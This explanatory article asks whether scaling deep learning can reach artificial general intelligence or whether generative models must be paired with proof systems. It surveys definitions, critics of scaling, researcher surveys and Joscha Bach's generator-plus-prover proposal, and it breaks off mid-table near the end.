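# Is deep learning enough for artificial general intelligence, or must generative models be joined to proof systems?

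## What does the question mean?

Deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, means training large neural networks on data. These networks have become more capable as companies have made them bigger and trained them on more data. Some researchers expect this to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across the whole range of thinking tasks. Others think that a network good at producing plausible ideas will always need a separate part to test them, often a proof system, in which a program can check every step of an argument. The dispute is hard to follow because people use both "AGI" and "deep learning alone" in several senses.

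### Neural networks and proof systems

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for words. The first layer multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Large networks have many billions of weights, which start out random. During training, a procedure measures how far the output is from the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

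A generative model is a network that produces new material resembling its training data. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, does this with text. After the initial training, developers train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Given "The capital of France is", the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and starts again. Nothing in this loop checks the sentence against the facts, so an LLM can produce a false statement, called a hallucination, as fluently as a true one.

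A proof system starts from rules that people have written down in advance. Here is a proof of three lines:

1. If a whole number is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, it is not prime. (definition)
2. 1,591 = 37 × 43, and both factors are whole numbers greater than 1. (arithmetic)
3. So 1,591 is not prime. (from lines 1 and 2)

A program can check this proof without knowing what prime numbers are for. It compares line 1 with a stored definition, does the multiplication in line 2, and confirms that line 3 follows by the rule that allows B to be concluded from A and "if A, then B". If 43 is changed to 47, the program rejects the proof. Lean, the proof assistant most used in recent AI mathematics, checks proofs of many thousands of lines in the same way. Checking a proof is usually much less work than finding one, and here a person or a program first had to find the numbers 37 and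 43.

Yang (2026) explains in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that neural networks and symbolic systems suit different kinds of knowledge. Networks generalize by interpolating between patterns they have learned, so they handle matters of degree well, such as whether two words are near-synonyms. Formal syntax is exact, and even a small departure from it is wrong. Symbolic systems capture that exactness, but people have to supply the vocabulary and the rules, which is feasible for theorem proving and so far intractable for everything an LLM can talk about. Yang's example is Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge as rules, which never reached that breadth.

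### When would a machine count as generally intelligent?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. Its standard is "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It divides intelligence into ten parts worth ten points each, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. In August 2026 the paper's website still listed only those two models, so current models have no official score.

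By this definition, GPT-5 fell short of AGI mostly for reasons that a proof system would not fix. It got full marks in mathematics, the field where proof checkers work best. It lost all ten points for storing long-term memories, seven for speed, and six each for vision, working memory and memory retrieval. Of these, only the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are part of memory retrieval, clearly involve work that a proof checker could do.

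Other definitions are based on work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted the report, and people revised it. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that shows how much the wording matters. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both dates may be outdated by now, but the 69-year gap came from the choice of target. Definitions do not explain all disagreement, since the report also notes that people in the same organization, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

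Some say the question is already settled. In an early 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current LLMs already are AGI. They define general intelligence as enough breadth across domains and enough depth within them, without requiring perfection or a human-like design. Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that the leading models had met the lower two.

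They judge machines as we judge one another. We infer that a colleague understands from what the colleague says and does, without looking inside their head. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy blog post, quotes their answers to some familiar objections. They argue that slow learning does not count against a model, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one. A lack of independent goals does not count against it either, since the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked. A model that remembers nothing from yesterday's conversation can meet this standard but cannot reach 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

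In the main reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the commentary changed the definition. They return to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 description of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Good results on known tests do not establish this ability, since developers can train for the tests. They also cite an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. This is a fair objection to inferring that models have the same abilities as people because their output matches. The paper's remarks on mathematics hold up less well, because it was written before the larger AI proofs of later 2026, when there were only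 isolated solutions of open problems to discount.

Other objections concern how the behavior is produced. In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argued that behavior is weak evidence of intelligence when we already know what produces it: engineers built LLMs to predict text, and that explains the output without any appeal to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued similarly in the comments at Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system to pass for human in language and then judge it by its language.

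Vannacci's argument seems hasty, because we can know a network's training objective without knowing what the trained network computes. Bergen concedes that researchers lack a detailed account of that computation. And if a known mechanism disqualifies a system, then adding a proof checker such as Lean to an LLM cannot help, because proof checkers are far better understood than any network. Oddly, no experiment comparing the two designs would then bear on AGI. Such experiments are informative only if whether a system is AGI depends at least partly on its performance.

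The argument intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and the field has no generally accepted test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He argued that the first LLMs were barely articulate but already general, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, tried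 Astra and found that it still lacked a creative spark.

A reader who agrees with the *Nature* commentary or with Agüera y Arcas should conclude that deep learning has already been enough, while one who agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues should ask about memory first. But even the first reader has to say what the successful systems consisted of, because the leading models of early 2026 did more than predict the next word. They wrote out their reasoning before answering, and developers had trained them partly on problems that a program can grade.

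### Five meanings of "alone"

Take the question "Is 1,591 a prime number?" and give it to five arrangements, each of which somebody might describe as deep learning.

1. *Bare network.* The model has to answer at once, with no tools and no written working. The number is odd, does not end in 5 and is not divisible by 3, so it looks prime. A network that has learned such cues may well answer "yes", which is wrong.

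2. *Chain-of-thought network.* The model first writes intermediate text: 1,591 is 1,600 − 9, that is 40² − 3², that is 37 × 43. Each written step becomes input for the next, which gives the model more computation to spend on the problem. No separate program checks the steps. If the model writes that 37 × 43 is 1,581, the slip stands unless later text happens to correct it.

3. *Checker-trained network.* Before release, developers gave the model a great many problems of this sort. A short program graded the answers, and training strengthened whatever working had led to correct ones. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Users receive the network without the grading program. Its working on 1,591 looks like that of a chain-of-thought network, with fewer slips if the training succeeded.

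4. *Tool-calling network.* The model writes a few lines of Python that divide 1,591 by every whole number from 2 to 39. The computer runs them and returns 37, and the model writes its answer. Python's arithmetic is exact, but the network's output still determines whether Python runs, what it calculates and what the user hears about the result.

5. *Gated system.* The network proposes a pair of factors, a fixed program multiplies them, and nothing reaches the user until the product is 1,591. The proposal 31 × 51 fails, and the system asks the network for another. If the network proposes "prime", the program demands a proof of that too.

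The same software can be combined in different ways. A model that tests a step in Lean and can then give any answer, whatever the result, is a tool-calling network. The combination is a gated system if the user sees only proofs that Lean has accepted.

A hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system is usually defined as one that combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, such as a proof checker, a planner or a program interpreter. Both sides would agree that a gated system is a hybrid and a bare network is not. They can disagree about a network trained with a checker. Someone who expects scaling to suffice can call it plain deep learning, since the finished product is only weights, while an advocate of hybrids can answer that a symbolic program supplied the training signal. Networks that call tools cause a similar disagreement. To the scaling side, a model using Python is like a person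 using a calculator, while an advocate of hybrids sees a network that needed a symbolic part to get its sums right. Hendrycks and colleagues are strict about at least one kind of outside help. They call reliance on search tools a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness in the model's own memory.

Advocates of hybrids also disagree about what counts as one. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes how the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules in its own shorthand. Gary Marcus, who has campaigned for neurosymbolic AI for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but denied that Astra is AGI. Yang, by contrast, groups chain of thought with ordinary LLMs,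 because the readable text appears only at the network's input and output, and prefers designs in which neural and symbolic components work in a feedback loop. If symbols in a network's own notes are enough to make a hybrid, then scaling can produce hybrids without anyone designing them, and the two camps have much less to argue about.

The software around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in another setup, which preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (TNW) adds that Astra reached 96.7% in the second setup even with its reasoning effort set to none. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) had reported a similar effect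 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains came from better memory, with no proof checker involved. A comparison between a hybrid and a network on its own should therefore give both the same memory, or the hybrid may get credit for gains that memory produced.

### Needed, useful and sufficient

A proof system is *needed* for AGI if AGI is impossible without one. A single generally intelligent network without a proof system would show that it isn't needed. A proof system is *useful* if adding one achieves the same abilities with fewer resources or more reliably. This has to be measured, and it may be true in one field and false in another. A part is *sufficient* if nothing else has to be added.

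The question about 1,591 shows the difference between needed, useful and sufficient. A chain-of-thought network can find 37 × 43 unaided, so a checker is not needed, though it is useful for catching mistakes. A program that only multiplies is not sufficient, because something else must propose the factors it tests. For a number this small, a program that tries every divisor is sufficient, so the network is not needed either. This no longer holds when there are too many possibilities to try.

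People are generally intelligent without a proof checker in their heads, so the claim that AI needs one must mean that neural networks have a defect which brains lack and which only a symbolic part can repair. Even if deep learning alone fails, it does not follow that a proof system is the missing part. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory could mean that networks need a new kind of memory. An LLM joined to Lean could prove theorems and still forget the people it met the day before.

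## Why do researchers disagree about scaling?

Scaling means improving models by adding parameters (weights), data and computation while leaving the basic method unchanged. Hardly anyone disputes that it has made models better. Researchers disagree about whether models will still lack something that general intelligence requires, however far they are scaled. Those who think so name very different things, such as learning on the job, a model of the physical world, or explicit symbols, and only some of them want anything like a proof system.

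### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay written before the LLM boom by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looks back on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the price of computation, which keeps falling exponentially. When computing power is fixed, building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. This helps at first, but within a few years much more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge often makes that computation harder to use.

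Sutton's main example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and the result dismayed them. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only the methods that let machines make their own discoveries.

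Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson," which people often cite against hybrids, is a weaker argument against proof checkers than it looks. Sutton names two methods that scale, search and learning. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, relied on search using exact, hand-written rules of the game, and learning played little part in it. Lean also provides exact rules for a search to use. Its core consists of rules of inference that don't specify how to find a proof, so a system can use any amount of computation to search for one that Lean will accept.

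Sutton's lesson counts more heavily against Cyc, the project to write down common sense as rules, than against a small, fixed logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a *Nature* feature from November 2025, reports that Cyc now holds more than 25 million rules and that many researchers think Sutton overstates his case. Stockfish, the best chess program today, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed moves. Sutton told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", but "manually crafted" describes Cyc's rules much better than it describes a small, fixed logic.

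### Could predicting text be enough?

*The Bitter Lesson* does not mention LLMs, so applying it to them requires a reason to think that a system can learn enough from text. The usual reason is that predicting text well requires a grasp of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page. A model that predicts the name by more than luck must have worked out from the clues who did it. In the same way, predicting the last line of a calculation means doing the calculation. If so, a model would be able to learn a great deal from text, because physics, arithmetic and people's motives all affect what people write.

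This shows that perfect prediction would require understanding. Training may still not produce that understanding, because a network can keep reducing its error for a long time by using shortcuts, such as the cues that make 1,591 look prime.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the case for scaling in February 2025, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On this view, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, but Altman expected the gains to remain continuous and predictable. Reed and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made an earlier version of the case in a 2022 paper, which said that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters". Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), who oppose this view, quote the paper in *Position*.

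Supporters also point to limits that critics predicted but later models overcame. In early 2022, for example, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no LLM, however large, would learn from text that pushing a table also moves the things on it, because nobody bothers to write this down. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

Formal language is a similar case. In 2023 Gary Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, described how GPT-3 had translated an English question into Cyc's formal language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output impressed the Cyc team until they read it closely and found that GPT-3 had written that the date was touching the object. *Nature* was still using this example in late 2025 to show how badly a network and a symbolic engine can work together,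 though GPT-3 dates from 2020. By 2026 models were writing long proofs in Lean, a formal language at least as strict as Cyc's.

This record is a good reason to doubt claims that an LLM will never do some particular task. It is weaker evidence that scaling alone suffices, because developers also trained the newer, bigger models with automatic graders, let them write out their reasoning and gave them tools. And some of the critics' complaints are not about particular tasks.

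### Why Sutton doubts language models

Sutton himself is now among the critics. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel argued that a system must build a model of the world to imitate trillions of words of internet text. Sutton disagreed. He said that LLMs imitate people, who do have a model of the world, and so learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, observes the consequences and receives a reward that determines whether the action was good. In Sutton's view, an LLM in conversation has no goal, and so has no comparable standard for whether a reply is right or wrong.

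Patel suggested combining the two, so that imitation would make a model good enough to get some answers right and rewards could then improve it. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a developer can give a system the goal of finding a proof and the consequences of each step can be computed, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He granted that nothing in principle rules out starting from human knowledge, but said it had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it.

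Sutton's objection about goals does not apply to every current model. A network trained with a checker has a goal, and the checker supplies the right answer. Sutton more or less concedes this in his reply about mathematics. His objection still holds for most of life, where no program grades the answers. That is also a problem for anyone who wants to attach a prover to an LLM.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton called LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They scaled enormously by absorbing the internet. But the internet is finite and people wrote it, so relying on human knowledge may eventually hold them back. Many companies hope to get past this limit with artificial training data. Sutton called that "a big mistake", since any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student, added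 that a person has to decide which artificial data are good. One of the hosts objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulator against real roads, and asked why the machine could not do this itself.

The biggest gap, for both of them, is that an LLM's weights stop changing once training ends. Notes and long prompts can carry information forward, but the network learns nothing from its users. Continuing the training does not work, because adjusting all the weights to fit one new example damages what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved. He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random weights,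 because ordinary training gradually uses up the randomness the network starts with. Javed thinks such a network would have to be trained from scratch, because it must learn how to learn along with everything else.

Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, dates the founding of their company, Oak Lab, to July 2026. That month Sutton told a conference in China that his full design could not yet be built and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. His design is still deep learning, with no symbols and no prover. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton mentioned Lean as an example of an easier problem, because in mathematics and Go people already know exactly what follows from each move. He said that no one had yet built a system that learns for itself a model of what follows from its actions and then plans with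 it.

### What do the other critics think is missing?

LeCun objects to LLMs rather than to deep learning, for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he explains why a method that works for text fails for video. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail is unpredictable anyway. LeCun would train one network to turn the input into an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and another to predict how that description will change. He compares this to the gas laws, which predict the pressure in a container without tracking individual molecules. One difficulty is that the first network can learn to give the same description of everything,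 which makes prediction trivial.

With such a "world model", a machine could predict the results of possible actions and search for a series of actions that leads to its goal. LeCun says this takes one component to search for solutions and another to check whether a proposed solution is good. That sounds a lot like a generator joined to a verifier, but he wants the search to use abstract, continuous descriptions instead of words and symbols, and *Nature* quotes him calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. He accepts that some systems already have an LLM produce many candidates and a second network pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive form of search.

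LeCun also complains about cost. Companies pay experts to write model answers, but the possible questions are endless, and an LLM that seems brilliant can produce nonsense when a question falls outside its training. He even says that developers must train an LLM for every situation it may encounter. This claim looks too strong now that GPT-6 Astra has done well on puzzle games that came without instructions. The argument about video holds up better, since those games are far simpler than a film of a busy street.

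Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single model. They favor many specialized agents, with a router that sends each task to the right one. Suppose a system learns from *N* examples, the full input has *D* dimensions (independent ways in which it can vary), and each of *K* separate tasks depends on at most *d* of them. Ignoring constants, they put the error at N^(−1/D) for a single model and K × N^(−1/d) for the agents. With ten billion examples, *D* = 50, *d* = 5 and ten tasks, the error is about 0.63 for the single model and 0.10 for the agents.

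Most of the large gap comes from assuming that the router makes hardly any mistakes and that the single model doesn't exploit the way the tasks divide up. A large network might well learn to divide them up internally. Even if Liao and colleagues are right, their agents can all be neural networks.

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, objects to how people measure progress. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were. By this definition, a more intelligent system needs less experience to become good at something new. Skill at chess is not evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough practice games or built-in knowledge. Someone who accepts this definition may see no progress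 towards AGI in steadily rising test scores if the amount of training rose just as fast. The philosophers and scientists who argued in *Nature* that LLMs already are AGI reject this standard, since they do not count slow learning against a model. Experiments cannot settle this part of the disagreement, because it is about what the word "intelligence" should mean.

Chollet's remedy does involve symbols. His company, Ndea, works on systems that use a neural network to guide the search for a short computer program that solves a problem. A program is precise and symbolic, and it can work on inputs nobody has tried. A system can find one from a handful of examples. The system tests each candidate on those examples, but this doesn't prove that the program will work on other inputs.

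Gary Marcus has made the longest-standing case for symbols. He starts from the variable, as in the rule "for any x, the output is x". In an experiment from the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, the network returned 1110, although anyone who had understood the rule would return 1111. Its training had never included a 1 as the last digit, so it had learned the examples without learning a rule that holds for every number.

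Today's LLMs have no trouble copying odd numbers, so the objection must now rest on harder cases and on reliability. A company cannot easily rely on a system that usually follows a rule if nobody can predict when it will stop doing so. Marcus has widened his proposal over the years. In *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling* (2026), he called for world models as well as neurosymbolic AI, and promoted a talk on why it matters more to check software now that LLMs write so much of it.

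Francesca Rossi of IBM comes closest to proposing a generator with a separate tester. In *Beyond big models*, she told Brodsky that a language model might produce an answer and a symbolic component could check whether it makes logical sense. Her evidence is that some models solve olympiad problems but fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. A logical check would catch an answer that contradicts itself, but not a false answer that is consistent.

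*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) goes furthest, arguing that deep neural networks are themselves poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling has little patience with the argument. "I'm a magpie," she told *Nature*. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." She thinks symbols help a system carry knowledge from one situation to another, but that Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea.

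### Scaling plus a few more ideas

Several leading figures expect scaling to provide much of what AGI needs and research to provide the rest. Brodsky lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who think scaling could bring AGI within reach, but Hassabis's own position is more cautious. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling to the maximum, because it will be at least a key part of an AGI system and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed, each as important as the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. He has mentioned continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as gaps. His position is hard to refute because it holds whether or not scaling is enough, but it may also be the most accurate summary of what anyone knows.

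Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy, has moved further away from it. He left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that another age of research was beginning. He thought making models a hundred times bigger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. His main worry was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours.

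This is close to Chollet's complaint, but Sutskever draws a different conclusion. He expects the answer to be a better way of training neural networks. As far as is publicly known, he hasn't given up the detective novel argument either. Prediction could require understanding even if current training is an inefficient way to acquire it.

### What do surveys of researchers show?

Almost everyone named so far has a stake in the answer. Altman sells access to large models, while Sutton, LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever have all started companies based on their own views of what comes next. A survey can at least include people with less to gain.

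In the most quoted survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that Rossi led at the time, received 475 responses for a report that a panel of researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. About 20% of the respondents were students. Two thirds worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

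The question covered all current approaches, not just LLMs or neural networks. Sutton, LeCun, Chollet and Marcus could all have answered "very unlikely" for contradictory reasons, and so could someone who thinks that today's hybrids are also missing something. Yet Brodsky reports the result as a belief that deep learning alone isn't enough, and the *Nature* feature describes the question as being about neural networks alone.

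A separate question asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives this as the view of "over 60 percent of researchers". But only a little over 55% of the respondents, roughly 260 people, chose to answer the questions about reasoning, and most of them said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. About 160 people, a third of the whole sample, said at least half.

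It is also unclear what "half symbolic" means. A network that calls Python once in a long conversation might get its only correct answer from that call, and there is no agreed way to express the call's contribution as a percentage. When the same people were asked what a process needs to count as reasoning, only 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver, and 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness, so many of them seem to have wanted symbolic components that didn't include a prover.

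There is little more recent evidence. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of AGI in early 2026, the latest large survey of experts they could cite was from 2023, and it asked about dates rather than methods. It does show that opinion can change quickly, because the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Rewording the question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The AAAI respondents answered before GPT-5 and well before GPT-6 Astra, and some may have changed their minds in either direction.

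The AAAI survey is good evidence that doubt about scaling was a mainstream opinion among researchers in early 2025, though announcements by company heads that AGI has arrived can obscure this. It is much weaker evidence that the doubters are right. A poll of computer-chess researchers in the mid-1990s would probably have favored human knowledge over brute-force search, yet Deep Blue relied heavily on search when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

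## What is the proposal to pair a dreaming model with a prover?

The proposal is to have a language model produce many unlikely ideas and a separate part of the system, a prover, pick out the few that hold up. It comes from Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. The best-known statement of it is only a few sentences long, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, from August 2023. Bach suggests turning up the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied, until the output is maybe "90% nonsense and 10% viable".

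Bach was replying to François Chollet's objection that language models only interpolate between things people have already written. Bach said that a model trained on most of the internet may already have almost every ingredient it needs, and that random variation can supply any others. The proposal needs a prover because this variation ruins most of the output. Unlike Francesca Rossi, who suggests a logical check on a model's ordinary answers to make it more reliable, Bach would deliberately make the model less reliable to get ideas it would not otherwise have.

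Bach had described his own thinking in similar terms a few months earlier, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*. He says that one part of his mind confabulates. He can ask it to be very creative, but then he can't trust what it produces. He therefore needs another part that reasons from first principles and keeps track of sources, so that he knows whether he has just made something up or somebody has proved it. The host objected that proof has no place in commercial art. Bach answered that all his thinking works this way, and that the analytical part also picks out ideas that suit the task. This part therefore does more than the word "prover" suggests.

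The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and Bach cited no experiment. His account of his own mind is a reason to try the design, but it can't show that a machine built this way would work.

### What does temperature do?

An LLM gives every possible next piece of text a score, *s*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature, *T*, enters the conversion:

p(i) = e^(s(i)/T) ÷ the sum of e^(s(j)/T) over all the options j

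This amounts to raising each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "This is really a problem about ..." and has only four words to choose from:

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numbers | 96% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| shapes | 3% | 15% | 24% | 27% |
| networks | 0.2% | 4% | 13% | 20% |
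| knots | 0.02% | 1% | 6% | 16% |

Raising the temperature T makes unlikely words more probable without changing how the words rank. If the problem really is about knots, a model will suggest this about once in 100 attempts at T = 1 and about once in 16 at T = 2.

But a high temperature applies to every word, including those where only one choice is right. Suppose it gives each word a 2.3% chance of spoiling the passage. About 10% of 100-word passages will survive, which matches Bach's figure, but only one 1,000-word passage in 13 billion will. So the proposal makes sense for short ideas, or for long arguments that the system checks as it goes. A system could also use a high temperature to get the idea and a low one to work it out.

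Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to choose options to which it already gave a small chance, but it adds no knowledge. It therefore meets Chollet's objection only if new ideas are mostly unusual combinations of old ones. Bach seems to think they are, or at least that nobody has shown what else is needed.

### Why "dreaming"?

Bach has long described minds as dreaming machines. Bach's *Machine Dreams* (2016), a talk summary from a hackers' congress in Germany, calls ordinary waking experiences "dreams constrained by sensory data". On this view, which many neuroscientists share in some form, the brain generates a picture of the world, and signals from the eyes and ears correct it. During sleep the corrections mostly stop, but the brain goes on generating. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a later talk in the same series, Bach says the same circuits produce both our dreams at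 night and the world we experience by day. Danaylov (2022), in *Joscha Bach on AI, Cosmology, Existence and the Bible*, quotes Bach defining intelligence as "the ability to dream in a very focused way".

An LLM at high temperature is like the sleeping brain in this picture, since it generates without correction. Bach told Rutt, in *EP 334 Worldviews*, that he has dreamt of square circles. Nobody can have seen one, because the definitions contradict each other, but in the dream he could not help believing he had. He concluded that before he claims anything based on such an experience, he has to break it into parts he can formally prove. The example is a good argument for a separate tester, because the mind that invented the square circle also believed it was real.

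The comparison with perception is looser. Our senses correct the brain's guesses many times a second, while the guesses are still forming, but a prover that filters finished ideas doesn't guide the generator as it produces them. A prover that checks each step and returns its error messages to the model would be closer to Bach's account of waking experience.

### How does the loop work?

Suppose a model at high temperature is writing down guesses about numbers. Four of them are:

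- Odd numbers are more honest than even ones.
- The sum of two odd numbers is odd.
- n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from 0.
- Every odd number is the difference of two squares.

To test these guesses, the system first has to translate each one into a formal language. The guess about honesty fails here because "honest number" has no definition. A search for counterexamples immediately refutes the next one, since 1 + 1 = 2. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

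For the guess about squares, the search finds no counterexample, so the system needs a proof. Any odd number can be written as 2k + 1, and (k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1. Lean can check this proof quickly, but something else has to find it. The word "prover" covers both finding and checking proofs, but only checking is reliably quick. A system with Lean but no way to search for proofs could not test most of its own guesses.

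The system then keeps the guesses it has proved and discards those it has refuted. It must also store the guesses it can neither prove nor refute. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, went unproved for more than 350 years, and a filter that kept only proved statements would have discarded it.

Statements that the prover has proved join a core that Bach calls "internally coherent". The system can then use the result about squares without proving it again. But in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a single entry that contradicts the axioms would allow the system to prove every statement it can express.

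Then the model proposes again, starting from a larger core. It might generate the conjecture that an odd number greater than 1 that isn't prime is a difference of two squares in more than one way. This is true, and it leads to a method of finding factors. The earlier result gives 1,591 = 796² − 795², which yields only the factors 1 and 1,591. But 1,591 is also 40² − 3², which gives 37 × 43.

Bach also suggested how the generator could learn from experience. A long prompt would serve as working memory, and when it filled up, the system would move material into a database. Overnight the system would "sleep and dream", meaning that it would train the database's contents into the model's weights and then start the next day with an empty database. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this needed no fundamentally new algorithms. That may be too optimistic, because nightly training would have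 to avoid the catastrophic forgetting that Richard Sutton describes.

Another gap in the loop is that a statement can be true without being worth keeping. A prover will accept 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on for ever, and a core full of such facts would be coherent. Bach wants ideas that "expand our thinking", but a proof checker can't measure that.

### What would the tester check?

Bach names several tests that a claim might have to pass before a system treats it as knowledge: consistency with axioms, proof, a known source and experiment. Each test needs different machinery and can let through a different kind of error. In *The Ghost in the Machine* he adds what he calls the first rule of epistemology, that confidence in a belief must equal the weight of the evidence for it.

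| Criterion | What a system would need | What could still slip through |
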